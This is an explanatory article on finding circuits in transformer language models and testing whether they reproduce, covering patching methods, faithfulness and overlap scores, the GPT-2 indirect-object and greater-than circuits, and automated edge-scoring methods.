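# Finding circuits in deployed language models and testing whether they reproduce

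## What a circuit is and what it means for one to reproduce

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour, such as choosing the verb form that agrees with a noun. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model does from its internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. Work on transformer language models began with toy networks around 2021 and has since reached models that companies sell to the public. Most of this work searched once for each behaviour and produced one circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, objected that researchers seldom report how much a circuit would change if they repeated the search. When researchers did repeat searches, the results were mixed and depended heavily on what counted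 as a repeat.

### How a transformer produces a prediction

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer takes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers, a vector. From then on, in the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made standard, the model keeps one running vector at each token position. This is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in:

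*stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output*

If we ignore a rescaling step, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Researchers can therefore ask what each part contributed.

Each layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, in "The Colosseum is in", a head at the last word can copy information about the landmark from an earlier word. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) work on each position separately. They expand the vector into a much larger set of units called neurons, pass each neuron's value through a nonlinear function, and compress the result back to the original size. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits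 into probabilities. If "Rome" has the highest logit, it is the most likely next word.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and circuit researchers still use as their standard test model, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. Any component can take input from any earlier one, so there are far more possible connections than components. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 connections.

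### Features, and why single neurons disappoint

Some neurons behave as if each stands for one concept, but many don't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention heads have the same problem.

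So researchers look instead for features, which are directions or patterns in a model's activations that stand for something recognisable. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the model's behaviour accordingly.

The usual explanation for the mixed-up neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked this out in very small networks. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles, but many more at nearly right angles. If each input activates only a few features, they seldom collide, and the model can tolerate a little interference. However, the neurons become harder to interpret because each one responds to several features. Barez and colleagues still class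 superposition in large models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can mix concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

A learned feature dictionary is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They hope that each direction stands for one thing. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder.

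### Circuits, ablation and patching

Researchers describe a model as a graph. The nodes are the model's parts, which may be whole heads and MLP layers, single neurons or features, depending on how detailed the analysis is. The edges are the routes by which one part's output reaches another. A circuit is a subgraph whose nodes and edges, researchers claim, together produce a given behaviour.

Barez and colleagues distinguish two ways of searching for circuits. In one, researchers look for the parts of a model behind a capability and test them on a dataset of prompts. In the other, they trace a single prompt, as researchers did for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs (maps of which features influenced which). The difference matters for reproduction because researchers who have traced one prompt have not yet made any claim about other prompts.

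Researchers find out which components belong to a circuit by interfering with them. A crude method is ablation, which sets a component's contribution to zero or to its average over many prompts to see how the output changes. But a component's activation carries many pieces of information at once, and ablation can remove them all together. After "The Colosseum is in", for example, the activations reflect that the text is English, that it is stating a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum.

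Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it on this same sentence. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. Then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. Both prompts are English and both ask for a place, so those facts cancel out, and any change in the output comes from the landmark. Suppose the logit for "Rome" normally stands 4 above the logit for "Paris", and the patch cuts that lead to 1. The component then carries a good deal of what tells the two landmarks apart. Repeat for every component of interest. (The gap between two logits is also the measure that *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends.)

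The direction of the patch affects which heads a researcher finds. Putting the Louvre activation into the Colosseum run shows what breaks the answer "Rome". Putting a Colosseum activation into the Louvre run shows what is enough to restore it. If two heads can each produce the answer alone, as happens in real models, breaking one changes nothing because the other still produces it, and a researcher who only tried breaking heads would miss both. If the answer requires both heads, restoring one has no effect, so a researcher who only tried restoring them would miss them.

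### Scoring a circuit

A circuit is necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and minimal if removing any part of it makes it reproduce the behaviour less well.

Researchers typically don't claim that a circuit is minimal, as Heimersheim and Nanda note. Evidence that a circuit is necessary can also mislead. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built circuits from whole heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models. With the most common search method, removing a task's own circuit hurt that task about as much as removing another task's circuit.

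Faithfulness is the usual measure of a circuit's sufficiency. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) defines it on sentence pairs such as "The books on the table" and "The book on the table". The measure uses the probability of singular verbs minus the probability of plural ones. It compares how much this difference changes in the full model when the input switches from "books" to "book" with how much it changes when only the circuit responds to the switch and every connection outside it stays frozen at its value for "books".

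*faithfulness = change with only the circuit responding ÷ change in the full model*

Suppose the full model moves from −0.30 to +0.50, a change of 0.80, and the circuit alone moves from −0.30 to +0.42, a change of 0.72. Faithfulness is then 0.72 ÷ 0.80 = 0.90, where 1 is a perfect score.

The ratio is unreliable when the full model's output barely changes. If the model's change is 0.02 and the circuit's is 0.10, faithfulness is 5, although the two differ by only 0.08 in probability. Wu and colleagues found individual sentences whose scores differed from 1 by as much as 20, and they attribute most such cases to the small denominator rather than to any serious fault in the circuit.

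A more serious worry is that the faithfulness score depends on how one silences the rest of the model, so a score reported without that method is nearly meaningless. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) sets everything outside the circuit to its average, while Wu and colleagues use the values from the other sentence. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six such choices. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested one of them in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and found that keeping all the outgoing connections of the chosen components, instead of only those the search had picked, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

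To compare two circuits as lists of parts, researchers use the Jaccard index:

*Jaccard index = parts in both circuits ÷ parts in either*

Two circuits of 10 edges each that share 8 contain 12 distinct edges in total, so their index is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67, even though they share 80% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and two circuits of equal size must share about 89% of their edges to reach it. A low index can still be far above chance, since two random 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small would score about 0.003 by Mahale's calculation.

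Overlap with a known circuit does not guarantee faithfulness. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), an automatic search produced a circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in a well-known hand-made one but had 0% faithfulness. Makou and colleagues report the opposite case, in which they repeated one search on the same kind of data in five open Pythia models and kept getting different edges, but the circuits performed the same function. Anyone who says that a circuit reproduced should therefore specify whether its parts, its function, or both reproduced.

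### Six ways to repeat a search

The mildest repetition uses new data from the same source. A connection's importance is averaged over a sample of prompts, so a new sample shifts it slightly, and connections near the cut-off can then enter or leave the circuit. Méloux and colleagues measured this on three tasks and three small models. The average Jaccard index was 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.561 under the bootstrap, which redraws prompts from the existing dataset with replacement. Someone choosing a circuit to study should check this first, because if the circuit changes when only the sample does, a change under any other condition is very hard to interpret.

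A circuit may also fail to reproduce when the prompts are reworded. Researchers usually generate prompts from templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots to fill, but a phrase like "the model's circuit for agreement" suggests a circuit that works in any wording. Méloux and colleagues got a reassuring 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports less reassuring results. Circuits from different variants of one task overlapped by 0.30 to 0.66 on average, and some failed outright when applied to another variant. In the worst case, on a task about which attribute belongs to which entity, a circuit from one variant scored 39% faithfulness on another variant whose own circuit scored 93%. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because different templates engage different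 circuits and the number of possible templates is unlimited. The results presumably differ in part because some studies changed the wording more than others. This matters most to anyone who hopes to predict or steer a model in use, since users don't write in templates.

Two analysts with the same model and data can also choose different ablation methods, scores and cut-offs. Mahale is concerned with what this means for auditing. European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and a circuit is worth filing only if a second competent auditor would file something compatible. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, on one task in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them yielded a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges, and the plain-language statements derived from them differed in 73.2% of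 pairs. The two most common statements contradicted each other, with one placing the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late layers. The study covers a single model and task, and circuits of equal size did agree with each other more than random ones would. But Li and Subramani saw something similar elsewhere. Two search methods applied to the same task gave circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.23, while one method applied to two *different* tasks gave 0.56. A circuit that appears under only one choice of method and settings may therefore reflect that choice more than it reflects the model.

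For a circuit built from features, reproduction also depends on whether the same features appear when the dictionary is trained again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting point. In one with 131,000 entries for the open model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across starting points. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another dictionary about 75% of the time on average. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the models, the dictionary sizes and probably the matching rules differ. In the GPT-2 study, the features that recurred carried most of the useful signal, while the others changed individually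 but together covered much the same region of activation space each time. It therefore helps to know which kind of feature a circuit uses before relying on any single node.

In one sense, a circuit reproduces if it also exists in another trained model. The same roles may recur, connected in the same way, but the edge lists are not expected to match, because head 7 in one model does not correspond to head 7 in another. Makou and colleagues cite earlier work that found consistent circuits for one task across the sizes of the Pythia family, and heads with the same function in several model families. The location of heads is less consistent. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study how models train, cites a finding that the layers holding the heads most responsible for telling word senses apart vary with the random seed. This sense of reproduction matters to anyone who wants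 to learn about language models in general rather than about one model.

Finally, another team can try to reproduce the circuit. Mahale describes a case where two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third found that both were partly correct but could not be compared with each other. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) includes replication tasks based on published findings, among them circuits for identifying indirect objects, comparing years and completing Python documentation. A circuit with public weights, prompts and code is a better choice than a more exciting one without them, because other teams can check it for mistakes.

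### Why production models are harder

A production model is one that a company offers as a product. It is usually large, and its weights are usually secret. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

Lack of access to a model's internals is the biggest obstacle to reproducing a circuit. Ablation and patching both require the model's activations, which customers who can only exchange text with it can't see. Only the developer, or someone the developer gives access, can find a circuit in such a model or repeat the search exactly. Outsiders can usefully apply the same method to an open-weight model, but that tests whether the finding holds in another model and doesn't check the original result.

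Finding circuits takes more computation in larger models. By Méloux and colleagues' formula, testing every connection exactly takes two runs of the model per connection per prompt. Even for a model as small as GPT-2 small, 1,000 prompts would require about 65 million runs. Researchers therefore use approximations that score all connections at once from a few passes, but these add their own noise. Méloux and colleagues also found circuits less stable in a Llama model with one billion parameters than in GPT-2 small. This suggests that circuits may be less stable in larger models, but it is only one comparison. The work also takes researchers' time. And most search methods explain the choice of a single token, as Barez and colleagues point out, whereas the behaviours that worry people in a product tend to unfold over many tokens.

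Companies also keep replacing their models. Each new version involves new training, so its heads and features may not be where the old ones were, and researchers have to search for the circuit again. Once a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer even check its behaviour against the published account. Open weights stay available, so Mahale could still run thousands of new searches on GPT-2 small in 2026, seven years after its release.

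## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, and whether other models have it

The most studied circuit in any language model is the one GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object (the person who receives the drink). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose this task because a simple rule solves it: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

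On 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Wang and colleagues searched the model's 144 attention heads for those that produce the gap and identified 26.

### Path patching

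Changing a head's output affects every later component that reads it, so an ordinary patch can't show whether the head affects the answer directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two by measuring the effect of one head, the sender, on one chosen receiver.

The receiver can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of a later head. A head compares its query, computed at the current position, with keys computed at the current and earlier positions. It then copies the values from the positions whose keys match.

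The method needs two prompts. One is the original sentence, and the other uses the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", which has no right answer. Then:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its output from the three-name prompt, and freeze every other attention head at its original output. Let the MLP layers recompute.
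3. Save the value that the receiver would now take.
4. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver with that saved value, let everything after it compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

Because the other heads stay frozen in step 2, the sender can't influence the receiver through them. If the logit difference falls a lot in step 4, the direct route from sender to receiver matters. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

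*Interpretability in the Wild* traced the circuit backwards from the logits. It first used path patching to the final residual stream to find a few late heads. It then patched paths into the queries of those heads to find the heads that influenced them, and repeated this back to the early layers.

### What the heads do

The search gave seven groups. In the usual notation, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

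| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the repeated "John" by a longer route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
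| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Help to produce the answer when the name movers are missing |

At the second "John", the duplicate-token and induction heads record the position of the first "John". The S-inhibition heads move this information to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of the name-mover heads. The name-mover heads then attend less to "John" and copy the remaining name, "Mary".

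The evidence for the name movers is fairly direct. On average, 59% of their attention went to the right name. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. For the name movers, that name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads turned out to carry two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in outputs from sentences where one signal was reversed or scrambled. A simple sum fitted the results well:

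*logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal*

Each signal is +1 when intact and −1 when reversed. With both intact, the formula gives 3.30 and the measured value is 3.55. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value is −3.16. The model relies more than twice as much on the repeated name's position as on its identity.

If the model works by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the first mention of the two names and John's gift, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" on 23% of passages. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, that figure was only 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

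### The original tests

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output on three-name sentences from the same template. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. They left the MLP layers intact. Removing every MLP layer after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads can't do the task without those layers, and the account doesn't explain what the layers contribute.

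Faithfulness also did not distinguish this circuit from a cruder one. A version with 13 of the heads, and no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, both should lose about the same amount of performance. The cruder circuit did badly when they removed whole groups of heads, because it lacked the full model's backup heads.

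The full circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that left a gap of 3.09 between circuit and model, out of an original 3.56. These sets mixed heads from several groups in no obvious pattern. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit omits and that the team could not identify.

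The minimality test required that removing each head change the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. For each head, the researchers could choose a set of other heads to remove first. Every head passed, but a few barely did. Removing either of the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 lowered the difference only from 0.45 to 0.41. The test ignores the direction of the change. After two of the three name movers had been removed, removing the third raised the difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

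### Backup heads

Path patching had shown that the three name movers were the main direct source of the right answer. But when Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now supplied the answer. The negative name movers also reduced the logit difference less, and one of them began to increase it.

Ablation alone would have led researchers to conclude that the name movers hardly matter. It measures what the model loses after the remaining components have responded, which can be far less than the removed component was contributing. Ablating heads one at a time would also have missed the backups, which do little while the name movers are working. Path patching to the output avoids the underestimate because it freezes the other heads, but for the same reason it can't reveal a backup until someone has removed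 the name movers.

The list of backup heads is somewhat loose. Wang and colleagues included the eight unassigned heads whose effect after the removal exceeded 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary. Only four of these behave much like name movers. They guessed that backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation of what happens during the ablation. In their view nothing switches on. The apparent backups were pushing against the main signal all along, and once the signal has gone, so has their opposition. To test this they varied the signal gradually. On their scale, a dose of +1 leaves a component at its normal value, 0 puts it halfway between its values on two contrasting prompts, and −1 gives it the value from the other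 prompt. They found that a later component's contribution to the answer roughly follows a straight line:

*contribution = baseline + slope × dose*

Suppose the baseline is 0.2 and the slope is −0.5. In the normal model the component contributes −0.3, which works against the answer. It contributes +0.2 at dose 0 and +0.7 at dose −1. A researcher who compared only the normal model with the fully altered one would think that a backup had switched on. But a backup's contribution should stay flat until the signal falls past some threshold, and then rise.

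Most of their evidence comes from four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged statements true or false. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed such a line, all with negative slopes. This is consistent with the original experiment, in which the negative name movers weakened. The other three heads remain unexplained, and a smooth, slightly curved response would also pass the test, but a sudden switch now looks unlikely for most of the heads.

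### Two retests

The 87% figure depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. They described a circuit made of particular connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, ablated the connections instead, keeping the original averages as replacement values and the original choice of token positions. This test most closely matches the circuit as described, and its median score was well above 100%, meaning that on a typical prompt the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they took replacement values from a single other prompt instead of an average, and fell again when they ablated at every token position instead of only those the circuit leaves out.

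The circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. If we average first and then divide the circuit's average by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, the circuit scores 89%. If we divide on each prompt and then average the ratios, it scores 138%. Dividing first also gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

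Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct ablation, because the choice partly defines the task. Setting a head's output to zero deletes even the information that a name should come next, so a circuit tested this way must include whatever supplies that information. Replacing the output with its average over similar sentences keeps that information. They showed this with a tiny model whose weights came from a known program, so they knew the true circuit. One connection carried only token positions, and it belonged in the circuit under zero ablation but not when its values were replaced with those from another prompt.

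This is a good defence of having several scores for one circuit, but not of the variation between prompts, which Miller and colleagues found even when they held the method fixed. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit and the model behave quite differently on many sentences.

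Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half the prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
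- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a randomly added, presumably useless path.

Two circuits that programmers had built into small models by hand passed all three tests. The indirect-object circuit failed all three.

This result is less bad than it sounds, because the equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the model does better on each prompt, not by how much. A circuit that did slightly worse than the model on every prompt would fail. In an easier test, the indirect-object circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, which rules out luck.

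The failure on minimality is more interesting because Wang and colleagues had reported that the circuit passed. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections with little loss of faithfulness. But Wang and colleagues counted a head if it mattered after other heads were removed, whereas Shi and colleagues removed connections from an intact circuit. A backup head can pass the first test while its connections fail the second. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether the circuit should include everything the model could use or only what it normally uses.

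### Induction heads, a part that recurs

All of this concerns one trained copy of GPT-2 small, so it doesn't show whether the same circuit would have formed if OpenAI had trained the model again from different random starting weights. The induction head is the best reason to expect that at least some of it would.

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it raises the logit of "ley", because "ley" followed "Durs" earlier. It works with a previous-token head, which has already recorded at the position of "ley" that "Durs" came before it. When "Durs" appears again, the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies the token there.

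Researchers test for induction heads with a string of random tokens repeated twice. Because the tokens are random, a head that attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and raises that token's logit, must be using the repetition itself. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 small did both. In the indirect-object circuit, though, later heads use their output to locate the first "John", not to predict the word after it. Wang and colleagues did not work out how. The same component can therefore have different uses in different circuits, so finding induction heads in another model is weak evidence that it has this circuit.

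### The circuit across training and model size

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used a fast approximate search to look for the whole circuit in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. EleutherAI released each Pythia model with 154 snapshots from its training. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task.

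In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the rise in performance on the task. Model size made little difference to the timing.

Individual heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance held steady. To find out whether the method of solving the task had also changed, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure three steps separately. They measured how much the name movers and related heads affected the output, how much the S-inhibition heads affected those heads, and how much the duplicate-token and induction heads affected the S-inhibition heads. For each step, they divided the effect of the expected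 heads by the effect of all components that could have contributed. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads acting on the output. They stayed stable through training and were similarly high in the larger models.

This is the best evidence that the circuit is more than an accident of GPT-2 small, but the match is imperfect. The 160-million-parameter model has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. GPT-2's negative name movers work against the right answer, but heads of the same type in Pythia help because they suppress the wrong name. A share of 50% also means that routes nobody looked for could matter a good deal. All the Pythia models learned from the same data with much the same design, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated models would be. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that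 automatic searches have also produced indirect-object circuits in larger models from other families, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, although these transfer unevenly between versions of the task.

### Training the same model again

Snapshots from a single training run can't show what a new run would produce. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares Pythia models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Heads that attend to the previous token, which are among the simplest parts of the circuit, formed in each model after roughly 2 billion tokens, but in different places.

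Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, examined all the heads. They trained 26 model designs from scratch, with 50 runs for each design of two, four or eight layers and five runs for each of two versions of GPT-2 small. They then measured how well each head in one copy could be matched in the others.

Head numbers are arbitrary, so they compared attention patterns. For a given prompt, a head's pattern is a grid of numbers showing how much each token attends to each earlier one. They measured the similarity of two grids by their cosine, which is 1 when the patterns are identical, and averaged it over 100 prompts. For each head they took the most similar head in the same layer of another copy, and then averaged over all the other copies:

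*stability of a head = average, over the other copies, of its similarity to the best match there*

A head whose best matches in three other copies scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have a stability of 0.8.

The middle layers were the least stable. In an eight-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. Allowing matches between heads in different layers raised the scores slightly but didn't change the trend. Middle-layer heads were also the least similar to other heads in their layer. This may partly explain their lower stability, since a head that resembles many others has more possible matches.

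Heads were less stable in deeper models, and stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Training with AdamW, a variant of the standard Adam algorithm that also keeps pulling the weights towards zero, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. This is encouraging for anyone who trains models and wants to reuse an analysis.

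In the 8- and 12-layer models that Bali and colleagues retrained, the least stable layer usually lay between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. In GPT-2 small, that range contains all the induction and S-inhibition heads, so if part of the indirect-object circuit is specific to one training run, it is most likely to be those heads. Bali and colleagues did not look for the circuit in their retrained models, but the retrained versions of GPT-2 small are public, so someone could check. They would first need to confirm that each copy does the task equally well, because retraining can change a model's behaviour as well as its internals. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of models with different seeds diverge during training, and that those of smaller models never reconverge.

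Attention patterns may also be the wrong thing to compare, since two heads can attend to the same words but copy different information from them. Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable than the heads that write to it, but they used different similarity measures for the two, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) looks for a core instead of heads. A core is a small set of directions in a model's activations that is enough for a task and without which performance drops to about chance. In six models from four families, ranging from GPT-2 small to a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, Schiffman found that the indirect-object task runs through two such cores at different points in the network. A single linear formula that maps one core to the other carried over between families. This is stronger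 agreement than the Pythia results, because these models differ in design and training data. However, the agreement is in the information that passes through the models, and different arrangements of heads could produce the same information.

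## The greater-than circuit: automatic search repeated on resampled data

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit by hand, and nobody is likely to repeat that work a hundred times to see how much the result varies. An automatic search is easy to repeat, so we know much more about how much its circuits vary. One standard test task is to complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number greater than 32, so that the war ends after it starts.

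### The task and its hand-found circuit

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) looked for a mathematical task that GPT-2 small can do in ordinary prose. They filled one template with 120 nouns for events with a duration, such as "war" and "pilgrimage", and with start years from 1102 to 1798. They left out years like 1700 because GPT-2 encodes each as a single token and so never completes it as two separate pairs of digits.

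Many answers are right, so they scored the model by its probability difference:

*probability difference = total probability of later years − total probability of all other years*

For a war that began in 1732, this score is the total probability of 33 to 99 minus the total probability of 00 to 32. It averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences. A model that always answered "99" would score higher, so the paper also compared the probabilities of the year just after the start year and the year just before it. The later year was 6 percentage points more probable on average, which shows that the model responds to the start year.

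For patching, each sentence had a partner whose start year ended in 01. A component that receives "1701" instead of "1732" favours any year after 01, including wrong answers such as 20.

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit of seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers, 8 to 11. The heads attend to "32" and copy it to the end of the sentence. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the scores of later years, and MLP 11 favours roughly the next fifty years. Two of the heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the indirect-object circuit. The probability difference was still 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's, when everything outside the circuit received the "01" sentence, but it fell to −36.6% when only the circuit received it.

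### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output:

1. Take a component and one of the edges leading into it.
2. Replace what that edge carries with its value from the partner prompt.
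3. Measure how much further this moves the model's predictions from the original ones. (The measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.)
4. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, delete the edge for good.
5. Continue until every remaining edge has had its turn.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which belonged to the circuit researchers had found by hand. But Conmy and colleagues warn that the algorithm isn't robust and fails at some settings. On two tiny models built to run known programs, it did poorly when it replaced activations with values from a partner prompt, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

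In one case the order in which ACDC tested the edges also changed the result. This can happen whenever two edges back each other up, since ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other.

### Scoring an edge exactly and approximately

Later methods score every edge in the intact model and choose among them afterwards. The exact causal score of an edge is the difference between two runs:

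*score = metric in the clean run − metric in the same run with that edge patched*

Patching an edge replaces the sender's clean output with its output on the partner prompt, but only in the receiver's input, then recomputes everything after the receiver. The edge's score is the resulting drop in the probability difference, so a fall from 0.82 to 0.70 gives a score of 0.12. A negative score means the edge was making the right answer less likely.

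Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids a separate run for every edge by assuming that the metric responds to each edge in a straight line:

*EAP score = (clean activation − partner activation) × slope*

The slope is the gradient of the metric, or how fast the metric changes as the receiver's input changes. Activations are vectors, so the formula multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Two forward passes compute the activations and one backward pass gives all the slopes, so the number of passes no longer depends on the number of edges.

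The trouble is that a slope at one point can be misleading. Suppose a neuron further on has already reached its maximum. Its slope is near zero, and EAP will give almost no credit to an edge that was responsible for pushing it there. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which comes from *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore moves the input from the partner prompt to the clean prompt in small steps and averages the slopes along the way:

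*EAP-IG score = (clean activation − partner activation) × average slope over the steps*

Wu and colleagues noticed that this average gives every step equal weight, even though an activation may hardly move in one step and jump in the next. Their conductance-based version (CEAP) multiplies each slope by the change that happened in that step:

*CEAP score = sum over steps of (slope at that step × change in activation during that step)*

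An example adapted from their proof shows why this matters. Edge A's activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, a total of 5/3. The slope is 1 in the first and third steps and 0 in the second, so the activation changes most when the output isn't responding to it. Edge B's activation rises by 1 in each step, with a constant slope of 1/3.

| Score | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.67 | 1.00 |
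| EAP | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| CEAP | 0.67 | 1.00 |

EAP and EAP-IG both wrongly rank A above B. (The paper prints the two EAP-IG scores at three times these values, but the order is the same.) Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when their effects only add up. In a transformer, later layers also combine effects nonlinearly, which the proof doesn't cover.

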